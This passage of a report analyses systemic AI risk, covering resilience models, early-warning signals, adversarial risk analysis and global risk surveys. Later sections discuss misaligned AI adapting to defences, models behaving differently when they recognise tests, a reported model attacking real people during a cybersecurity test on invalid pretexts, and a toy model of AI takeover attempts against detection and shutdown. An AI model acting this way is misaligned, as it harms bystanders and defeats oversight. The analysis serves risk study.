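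None of the reported break-ins appears to have caused another, but they probably shared some causes. The developers were running similar tests on models that had become good at hacking at about the same time, and they may have used similar training to make the models persist with a task. The timing of the reports is weaker evidence of a link, because one company's disclosure gives the others a reason to search their own records.

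The incidents show that companies can share a weakness without sharing a model or a supplier. If a risk model's dependency map lists only technical connections, these developers will appear independent.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports and voluntary submissions. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, how it unfolded and how long repairs took. That may be enough to justify drawing an arrow on an impact chain.

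Failure rates can't be calculated from incident reports because nobody counts the AI systems in use or the hours they run. If reported incidents doubled while the number of agents grew fivefold, each agent would appear to have become safer, although society would face more incidents. The apparent improvement in safety would be false if companies had simply become less willing to report.

Selective reporting also distorts estimates of β, even though these need only the share of failures that hit several organisations at once, not the missing count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 AI failures in a year, of which 20 (2%) are shared. If journalists report half of the shared failures and only 2% of the others, the database will contain 10 shared failures and about 20 single ones, so the shared fraction will appear to be a third. A database can also understate the fraction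 if it lists one faulty update as ten unrelated incidents at ten companies.

Recording the model, its version and the time of each failure would help with this last problem, because several reports about the same version on the same day would point to a shared fault. AI providers could probably go further, because they know which customers were running a version when it failed, including those who had no trouble and so would not appear in news reports.

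## Slow erosion, feedback and rapid change

A list of incidents does not show how well a country recovered between them. Ten outages in ten years might leave it as strong as before, or barely able to cope with an eleventh. Stock-and-flow models can represent this kind of cumulative damage. But the erosion must still affect something people can measure, and AI is changing so fast that old measurements soon become misleading.

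### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bathtub. Flows add to it or reduce it, like water entering from the tap or leaving through the drain. The resilience that wears away in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is a stock.

In the invented country, let recovery capacity stand for trained staff, spare parts, emergency money and public patience, combined in a score from 0 to 100. All the numbers here are illustrative. Capacity starts at 100 and regains up to 5 points a year, and each disruption costs 10:

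capacity next year = capacity this year − (10 × disruptions) + 5, but never above 100

If a disruption happens every two years, the country recovers fully each time. If one happens every year, capacity falls by 5 points a year and reaches 40 after 12 years. The twelve disruptions would look identical in an incident database, but the last one would strike when the country had 45 points left. If the country needs 50 points to handle a long blackout, it could handle one in the first year but not in the twelfth.

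Irregular timing lowers average capacity. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether a disruption happens. The average is still one every two years, but capacity after 12 years averages about 88, and about one time in eleven it is 70 or lower. This happens because several disruptions close together drain capacity, but long quiet periods can't raise it above 100.

Recovery may also depend on how much capacity remains, because exhausted crews repair less. If capacity regains 5% of its current level each year instead of a fixed 5 points, yearly disruptions reduce it to about 20 after 12 years rather than 40. One disruption every two years, which was harmless before, now causes a decline too, but capacity would still be 98 after 12 years, so the decline would be almost impossible to see in the records.

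A single score is crude because money can't immediately replace a missing engineer. A better model would track staff, parts, money and trust separately, and would need data on how fast each one runs down and recovers.

### Two hurricanes in two weeks

A disaster can strike before recovery from the last one is complete, as happened in Puerto Rico in 2017. Hurricane Irma passed just north of the island on 6 September and cut off power to about a million customers. Crews were still reconnecting some of them when Hurricane Maria hit on 20 September and blacked out the whole island. FEMA, the US emergency agency, had sent most of the supplies in its Puerto Rico warehouse to the US Virgin Islands after Irma, so little was left when Maria arrived. Restoring power to everyone took about 11 months.

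Maria was strong enough to cause a blackout by itself, and the power company was already bankrupt and behind on maintenance, so the empty warehouse shows Irma's effect more clearly than the wrecked grid does. In the stock model, two weeks of recovery would regain only 0.2 points.

### Tipping points and slower recovery

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback moves it into a different state. Suppose again that capacity regains 5% of its level each year, and that many small disruptions together remove 4 points a year. At a capacity of 80, gains and losses balance. Capacity climbs back to 100 if it starts at 81, but falls towards zero if it starts at 79, even though the disruptions are no bigger.

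As the yearly losses grow, the tipping point moves closer to 100 and the country takes longer to recover from even a tiny extra shock:

| Yearly loss from small disruptions | Tipping point | Time to regain one lost point, starting from 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40 | About 4 months |
| 4 points | 80 | About 1 year |
| 4.9 points | 98 | About 14 years |

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed using such a slowdown as a warning sign. Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, even when their details have little in common. An observer could apply a small shock and time the recovery, or look for the effects of slow recovery in ordinary fluctuations. A simple model of those fluctuations is:

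next deviation from normal = a × current deviation + a new random shock

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement. As recovery slows, a rises towards 1, so each measurement looks more like the one before. Statisticians call this rising autocorrelation. Shocks also pile up before earlier ones have faded, which increases the variance, or spread, of the measurements:

variance = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − a²)

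If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

### Successes, false alarms and missed transitions

The best evidence for these signals comes from lakes. In one experiment, researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and used a neighbouring lake as a comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, according to *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes another lake whose sediments show swings between clear and murky conditions years before it turned permanently murky.

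Scheffer and colleagues also cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The choice of periods weakens this evidence. The researchers looked at periods they knew had ended in an abrupt change, so we can't tell from their sample how often autocorrelation rises without one following.

Later work that included stable systems was more discouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no such transition.

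In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five beehives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated hives that survived. They scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With temperature readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored higher, at 0.66, though ten hives are too few for a precise comparison. In simulated colonies, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, much longer than a beekeeper could wait.

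Systems do not always recover more slowly from disturbances before a rapid change. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, found no such slowing before crashes in three US and two European stock indices, although they suggest that rising variability could still signal danger. Markets are a difficult case for warning signs because traders exploit predictable patterns until they disappear.

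A large, sudden shock can also push a system past a tipping point without the system gradually approaching it first. In the invented country, a faulty update that disables all three networks would be such a shock. At best, slower recovery might warn that the country was becoming less able to withstand one. A lack of warning would not show that the country was safe, either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable behaviour in one part of a system can mask slower recovery in another, so an observer who measures the wrong part may see no warning.

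### Data for institutions and markets

To apply these signals to an institution, researchers would need a long series of similar small shocks, a consistent measure of recovery, and records from comparable institutions that did not fail. Suppose the correlation between one measurement of a grid's repair backlog and the next rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Distinguishing that rise from chance would take roughly 240 measurements, 120 at each level. Collecting them would take just under five years with weekly figures and 240 years with yearly ones.

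Power grids are therefore a better candidate than governments. They have frequent minor faults, and engineers can record how long each repair takes. Drills in restoring power by hand can serve as the small deliberate shocks that Scheffer and colleagues describe. Markets produce plenty of price data, but crashes are rare, and the rules and participants change between them.

The beehive example suggests that measuring the stock itself would be simpler. The grid company could count the staff who can restore power without AI, instead of trying to infer their decline from fluctuations in the backlog.

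### Loss of influence without a disaster

Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing their work, is a harder case because it may involve no hazard event and no visible loss. For example, the invented country's output might grow by 3% a year for 20 years, ending about 80% higher, while the share of government decisions that officials could reverse in practice falls from 90% to 20%.

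*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect the decline until they have given up authority. It also repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Nobody knows whether those thresholds exist or, if they do, where they are.

Sahoo (2026) attempts to model the process with a stock in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a speculative workshop paper. The stock is the capacity of human institutions to question and change AI decisions. In the model, each visible crisis draws experts and money away from long-term work. Institutions then delegate more to AI, which shrinks their capacity further. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years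 with standard safeguards.

Those dates depend on assumed rates of decline, not measured ones. A capacity that shrinks by 8% a year falls to a quarter of its original level in about 17 years, while one that shrinks by 4% a year takes about 34. The model's structure is more useful than its dates, because it suggests protecting the flow that refills the stock. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that governments could not divert during a crisis, which may be worthwhile even if the dates are badly wrong.

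A model of this kind needs a measurable stock to stand for human influence, and the obvious candidates have problems:

- **Wages as a share of the economy** are easy to track, but people could keep political power while earning less, or lose it while earning more.
- **The share of decisions that people make** will fall whenever they delegate routine work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people can still revise or replace the arrangement.
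- **People's reliance on chatbots** is possible to study now, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does so. But it distinguishes the disempowerment it finds in individual conversations from the more permanent, structural kind.

The ability to reverse decisions is probably a better measure. A government could plant 100 wrong decisions in a controlled exercise each year and count how many its staff found and reversed within a month. If the number fell from 80 to 20 over a decade, people would have lost some influence, even if the economy was doing well. Counting how often officials overrule an AI system would not be enough, because a fall from 50 reversals a year to five could mean that the officials had lost their skills or that the system had improved.

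Even this test would cover only decisions with a known right answer, so it would provide little evidence about whether citizens could still change the government's goals. To study that, researchers might track how long it takes a clear public majority to change a policy. A long delay would not necessarily be due to AI, though, because governments ignored majorities long before AI existed.

### Incident records that go out of date

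The speed of AI progress creates a separate problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold a year:

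2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

AI models' longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. An incident report from early 2025 therefore describes much weaker systems than those available in November 2026. Expert forecasts also go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged by early March that her mid-January predictions for the year were much too conservative.

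There are two reasons not to read "tenfold" too literally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Also, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

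Progress is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. But even if horizons doubled only once a year, a model involved in an incident five years ago would have a horizon 1/32 as long as that of today's models.

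One response is to give older incidents less weight. Suppose an analyst halves an incident's weight for every 3.6 months of age. Even a very long record then counts as only about five months of fresh data. If the grid's agents have 40 minor faults a year (an illustrative figure), the whole record counts as about 17 faults. If two of those also affected the other networks, the shared fraction β could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Nobody has shown that failure patterns change as fast as time horizons do, so this weighting may discard too much useful data.

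Treating each link in the chain separately may work better. Records of how AI agents fail go out of date quickly, but records of how a blackout affects hospitals stay useful until the hospitals change their generators or procedures. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes on each task while operators give them more tasks and more authority, so a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into more failures.

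### Why climate scientists can forecast changing hazards

Climate scientists also study changing hazards, so old flood records are a poor guide to future floods. They can make up for this with physical models. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which helps explain why the heaviest rain gets heavier. The physical laws behind that figure will still hold in a climate nobody has observed, and scientists can test their models against past climates.

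AI has no comparable law linking a model's capabilities to its rate of dangerous failures. Scaling laws forecast how well a language model will predict text as developers increase its size and training, but not how often an agent will open the wrong switch on a power grid. A grid company could partly fill this gap by running every new version through simulated emergencies and estimating its failure rate from the results instead of from old incidents. The tests would need to become harder as the models improved, and a model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

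### Faster defence and recovery

Defences may also improve. AI can help engineers find software flaws, spot a failing transformer or plan the order in which to restart a grid. In the first version of the stock model, raising the yearly recovery from 5 points to 10 would let the country absorb one disruption a year indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap between AI capabilities and human control does not prove that there is danger, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

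But speeding up recovery as much as disruption may not be enough. If recovery doubles from 5 points a year to 10 while 10-point disruptions double from one a year to two, the country's net loss doubles from 5 points a year to 10. Recovery may also speed up less than disruption, because much of the recovery work is physical. Engineers can sometimes fix control software in a day, but a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

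## Attackers and AI systems that adapt to defences

A grid company that waits a year for a replacement transformer has a fair chance of avoiding another bad storm in that time, because a missing transformer doesn't make storms more likely. An attacker can find out that the transformer is missing and strike before the new one arrives.

### Choosing the moment

Suppose the grid's defences are down for one month in twelve. A hazard that is equally likely to arrive in any month has about an 8% chance of arriving while they are down, whereas an attacker who can observe the defences and wait will always attack during that month.

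If an attack has a 90% chance of success in the weak month and a 10% chance in any other, an attack at a random time succeeds about 17% of the time:

(1/12 × 90%) + (11/12 × 10%) ≈ 17%

The patient attacker succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who averaged the strength of the defences over the year would underestimate this attacker's chances by a factor of five.

Attackers will only wait so long, though. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some minimum. With a higher minimum, an attack is more likely to succeed, but the attacker waits longer for the chance. If each of the invented country's three networks were weak in one month out of twelve, at random, at least two would be weak together about once in four years, but all three only about once in 144 years,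 which is longer than most attackers would wait.

An attacker could also wait for a storm, whereas an accidental failure would coincide with one only by chance. Accident records are therefore a poor guide to how often systems would fail together under attack. Even if only a tenth of accidental failures had a common cause, an attacker who found a fault in the shared AI model might well use it against all three networks at once.

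### Criticism of probability-based terrorism risk analysis

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on this formula to decide which infrastructure to protect:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. In the timing example, one attack a year times an average vulnerability of 17% gives 0.17 successful attacks a year. But a patient attacker waits for the month when vulnerability is highest, so the true figure is 0.9. Cox also argues that the scores are subjective, can't simply be added across targets and don't show how best to divide a budget.

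Brown and Cox add that an estimate can change the risk it describes. They imagine an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work. The attack ranked third then becomes the most likely.

Keeping the ranking secret would solve that problem, but not the one in their next example. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker had to choose blind, protecting only against B would save the most lives. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting only against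 B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. A defender who relied only on the two probabilities would make the worse choice, even though both are accurate, because they leave out what the attacker would learn.

Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will then sometimes give up. Their numbers don't support this. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker can't research either plan.

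Past attacks can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox give these hypothetical records:

| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who saw only that row would protect against type A, but pushing attackers towards type B would roughly double each group's success rate.

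Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt but still find probabilities useful. Ezell and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of each attack under present defences, then estimating it again when the defences change. They also point out that people who avoid numbers often use vague language instead. A 1951 US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and its writers later turned out to have had anything from a 20% to an 80% chance in mind.

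In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't base an estimate on knowledge that only the attacker has. They are right, although repeated estimates would still catch some shifts between targets. Repeating the estimates works best for frequent attacks that do limited damage, and is much less useful if the first successful attack is a catastrophe.

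### Adversarial risk analysis

Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind. Adversarial risk analysis does this while allowing for uncertainty about the attacker. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a remedy for weaknesses in two older approaches, game theory and conventional risk analysis. Game theory usually assumes each side knows a great deal about the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic for criminals and spies. Conventional risk analysis avoids that assumption but can't represent strategic thinking.

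Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate three kinds of uncertainty. The defender doesn't know how an attack would turn out, what the attacker wants and believes, or how the attacker makes decisions. Some attackers calculate carefully, while others follow habit. When the attacker can see the defences before choosing, the analysis goes roughly like this:

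1. Choose a possible defence.
2. Draw an attacker at random from the range the defender considers plausible, with particular aims, beliefs and resources.
3. Work out which attack that attacker would choose after seeing the defence.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose each attack is its estimated probability.
5. Calculate the average loss, then do the same for every other defence and compare.

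Suppose an attacker can make one attack a year, on either the invented country's grid or its payments network, and a successful attack on either costs $10 billion. An attack has a 60% chance of success against the grid and a 40% chance against the payments network. For the same money, the government can either reduce only the grid's chance to 20%, or reduce the grid's to 35% and the payments network's to 30%. These numbers are illustrative.

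| Defence | Average yearly loss if the attacker always strikes the grid | Average yearly loss if the attacker picks the easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Protect the grid only | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Protect both partly | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

An analyst who treated the attack like a storm would protect only the grid and expect to save $4 billion a year. If the attacker then moved to the payments network, the saving would be only $2 billion, and protecting both would have been better.

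But some attackers don't switch targets. A hostile state might want a blackout and have no interest in payments. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces such an attacker, protecting only the grid gives an average loss of $3.4 billion, slightly less than protecting both. The two options break even at 25%. The government therefore needs to estimate the probability that the attacker cares only about the grid. This is hard, but more useful than estimating the probability of an attack on the grid, which depends on what the government protects.

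Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to estimate. A defender may also need to consider what the attacker expects the defender to do, and each further layer of this reasoning requires more guesses.

The analysis can also include recovery, as in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), where the defender sets up protection, the attacker strikes, and the defender then recovers. Dependency maps are useful here because the loss depends on how far the damage spreads. Brown and Cox make a similar point about power grids, where an attack on one substation matters mainly if it could cause a widespread blackout. Their criticism of probabilities therefore also supports studying the whole system.

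### People who misuse AI

The cyber-misuse model by Murray and colleagues uses fixed links between AI test scores and the factors that determine losses. It can show how a more capable AI would change each kind of attack, but ransomware gangs in the model would not switch to larger firms if small firms improved their defences.

The same kind of switching can weaken a safeguard at a single AI company. Suppose a criminal's attack has a 60% chance of success with the best AI model, 40% with the second best and 30% with no AI. If the best model's developer blocks the criminal completely, the criminal switches to the second-best model and the chance falls to 40%. If every developer blocked the criminal, the chance would fall to 30%, so the single company's safeguard provides only two-thirds of that reduction.

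AI could also make it easier for attackers to research their options. In Brown and Cox's example, being able to check plan B in advance raised the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72%. Defenders can use AI to make the same checks and fix the weaknesses they find, so the effect on risk depends partly on who checks first and how long the repairs take.

### Misaligned AI that acts strategically

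A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could adapt to defences without any human attacker, which a mechanical part such as a pump can't do. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient for advanced AI because the system itself can discover and exploit previously unknown ways of failing.

Adversarial risk analysis fits this problem better, but an AI's aims are much more uncertain than a human attacker's. Most criminals want money, whereas a developer may not know what a misaligned AI wants, or whether it has stable aims at all. Analysts have the advantage that they can run the same AI thousands of times under different defences. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that AI models have become more aware of being tested as they have become more capable, and this weakens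 estimates drawn from tests.

During a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

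These results are good evidence that a model may harm people to complete a task. They are weaker evidence of an AI with long-term plans of its own, because the model was pursuing a goal its testers had set.

### When one capable AI would be enough

The case for single-threat analysis is strongest when an AI is far more capable than the people trying to stop it, as in a decisive scenario. If such a system can find and exploit any weak link, its capability and aims determine the outcome, and a map of how payments depend on electricity adds little.

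Suppose there are 100 independent ways for an AI to seize control of a country's essential services, each with a 5% chance of working. An AI that can try them all has a 99% chance of success. Closing off half of them lowers that chance only to 92%. Closing off 90 lowers it to 40%, but if the AI then improves until each remaining way has a 50% chance of working, its overall chance rises back above 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who expects very capable AI soon might concentrate on the AI itself rather than on closing off ways to attack.

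Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human ratings, now heads the Alignment Research Center. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He also told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did not give a figure but told the Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

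These are expert judgements, and no accident record could confirm them. Christiano's definition also allows for many AI systems acting together, so his forecast isn't specifically about one system. He hopes governments will slow AI development, and if they do, his warning could help prevent the outcome he predicts.

The 99% figure assumes that failed attempts cost the AI nothing. If some of them lead people to detect the AI and shut it down, the chance that it succeeds first is:

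P(success) ≈ s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a shutdown. With 100 possible attempts, the illustrative results are:

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | No failed attempt leads to a shutdown | 10% of failed attempts do | 30% of failed attempts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 99% | 34% | 15% |
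| 50% | Over 99% | 91% | 77% |

In the first two rows, detection and shutdown make a large difference, and both depend on institutions. Someone has to notice the attempt, have the authority to act and be able to run essential services without the AI. Officials may hesitate to switch off the agents if doing so would black out the country. Practising manual operation and keeping separate backups would make that decision easier. In the last row, the AI will probably succeed despite these measures.

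An AI also needs less capability to cause a catastrophe if it already operates the grid, the payments network and the emergency network, because it has less to break into. Christiano's concerns include weak security at AI companies and governance too immature to detect problems when they start.

Recovery matters most after an attempt that fails or only partly succeeds, because an AI in full control could prevent people from rebuilding. Brown and Cox recommend investing in resilience, meaning systems that keep working or recover quickly after many kinds of disruption. Defenders then don't need to guess the attacker's next target correctly, although a strategic attacker could also target the backups.

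But there may be little time to build that resilience. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

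## Combined risk assessments tried so far

Several groups have tried to assess many interacting dangers, and some have included AI. Their work on AI consists mainly of scenarios and surveys of expert opinion, which are hard to check. Researchers have checked combined assessments of floods, storms and nuclear reactors against real events more often, with mixed results.

### Five catastrophes by 2075

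In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim (2024) asked how many catastrophes would have to coincide to put humanity on a path to extinction. He wrote five scenarios, about runaway AI, a climate cataclysm, an accident with synthetic biology, a third world war, and a long boom that ends in collapse. In the AI scenario, AI systems and human elites help each other take over major institutions after 2050. In the biology scenario, engineered compounds leak from laboratories in 2047 and 2067 and get into drinking water.

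To quantify the scenarios, Undheim extended the trends of 19 published indicators, such as GDP and trade, to 2075 and adjusted them where a catastrophe struck. A "high" impact changed an indicator's growth rate by 50% and a "medium" impact changed it by 30%. He based the timing on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects would last about a decade and be worst in the first five to seven years.

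In the model, the world recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years. For combinations of catastrophes, Undheim made growth negative and allowed very little rebound before 2075. In a "monster" scenario, where everything goes wrong, he also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3. He refers to "measured interaction effects", but his description of the method includes no measurement to support the multiplier.

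His main result is that the world would still not have recovered by 2075 if several catastrophes struck close together around 2050. This result probably depends more on the missing rebound than on the multiplier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an economy shrinks by 4% a year from 2050. The table gives its size in 2075 as a share of its size in 2050.

| Yearly decline | No rebound by 2075 | Growth of 2% a year returns after ten years |
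|---|---|---|
| 4% | 36% | 89% |
| 5.2% (4% × 1.3) | 26% | 79% |

Undheim acknowledges that his model does not allow the kind of sharp recovery that followed the Great Depression. He therefore assumed the lack of recovery, so the model gives no evidence that a real combination of catastrophes would prevent recovery.

The number of catastrophes needed also varies within the paper. It is three to five in the abstract, assuming the catastrophes interact modestly, five to seven in the discussion if their damage only adds up, and "two or more" in the conclusion. Some of the growth figures are odd too. In the war scenario, GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 and back near the 2025 level by 2075, which would take growth of about 38% a year.

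Economic output is a poor measure of extinction, because the world economy supported three billion people in 1960, when it was less than a quarter of its present size. A sudden fall to that size could still kill a great many people, but Undheim did not model deaths and recommends that later studies do. Output is an even worse measure of AI risk, because in his runaway AI scenario GDP climbs steeply while people lose control of their institutions.

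By contrast, the 145 experts in a related survey, reported in *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023), did not think 2075 was a relevant date for human extinction, though they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Technology worried them more than the other factors, especially AI combined with biotechnology. The survey also supported the five factors behind the scenarios, but only weakly, because the questionnaire included summaries of those scenarios. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the same experts might now give earlier dates.

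### A shortlist of hazards that could escalate

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) searched a list of 302 hazards for the few that could grow into a global catastrophe. Their report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, was a joint project of the UN's disaster office, the International Science Council and several research centres. The UN office and the Council had already catalogued the hazards. The team reviewed the literature on catastrophic risk, used 254 survey responses from specialists and held two online consultations.

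Ten hazards made the shortlist:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents (including nuclear winter), radiation, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

AI is not among the ten. The catalogue did not seem to include AI hazards, so the team added AI separately, along with climate change, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards. That seems sensible, but it also shows a weakness of working from a list, because survey respondents can't select a hazard that isn't on it.

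The shortlist depends on judgement about a question outside everyone's experience. The team's threshold for a global catastrophe includes the death of at least 10% of the world's population, roughly a hundred times the toll of COVID-19. A volcanologist may know how far ash would spread but not whether governments would survive the resulting famine.

The team's account of what the ten hazards have in common is more useful than the ranking. For example, they can spread by themselves, overwhelm the usual emergency response and erode trust. Stauffer and colleagues suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop a hazard's growth. In the invented country, one such action would be updating one network at a time, which would work whether or not anyone had correctly estimated the chance of a faulty update.

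### The World Economic Forum's network of risks

The best-known diagram of interacting global risks is the network in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. It links 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Inequality is the most connected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn.

The lines between risks represent counts of survey answers, not established causal links. The World Economic Forum showed each respondent ten of the 33 risks, chosen at random, and asked them to name up to five others that each was likely to trigger. It added up the answers from the 934 people who paired at least one risk with a consequence, and left out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents had chosen.

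A thick line therefore means that many people believe in a link, not that the effect is large. With ten risks per person, at most about 280 people would have judged the consequences of any one risk. If 50 of them were engineers who knew of a serious link that the others had never heard of, the link would probably fall below the cut-off and be left out.

The size of a dot can also mislead, because it counts links in both directions. A risk that many others cause can look as influential as one that causes many others. A government that cut inequality because it had the biggest dot might reduce a symptom without addressing its causes.

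Some of the risks also overlap. AI ranks 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The Forum suggests this may be because respondents see AI's harms as distant or count them under other headings, such as misinformation. In the second case, part of the link between AI and misinformation comes from how people define the two. The rankings also depend on the question. AI ranked eighth when respondents chose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, though only 4% chose it.

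People's opinions about risks can change faster than the risks themselves. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 report on global risks. Concern about AI had risen sharply, while the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than that of any other risk. Pathogens have probably not become less dangerous since COVID-19, but people think about them less. If an analyst took interaction strengths from surveys like these, the estimates would partly reflect recent news coverage.

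The Forum says that its report does not offer predictions. Its network is a reasonable record of what leaders and experts worry about and could help a government decide which links to study, but it can't supply the numbers needed to model them.

### MYRIAD-EU in five European regions

Researchers have done more practical work on natural hazards. MYRIAD-EU, a project funded by the European Union, ran from 2021 to 2025 and tried out one framework in Scandinavia, the Danube region, Veneto in Italy, the North Sea and the Canary Islands. Hochrainer-Stigler, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Operationalizing systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*. The framework has six steps, shown here with a hypothetical application to the invented country:

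| Step | What analysts do | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | Decide what to include and how the parts connect | Include the three networks and their AI supplier |
| 2. Direct risk | Estimate what the hazard itself damages | A faulty update stops the grid's agents |
| 3. Indirect risk | Estimate what fails because something else has failed | Payments stop when the batteries run down |
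| 4. Evaluate | Decide with local people which risks are acceptable | A one-hour payments outage is acceptable, but a day is not |
| 5. Choose measures | Look for measures that work against several hazards | Manual drills help after a storm as well as a faulty update |
| 6. Look ahead | Ask how the system will change, then repeat the steps | Agents may also run the water supply in five years |

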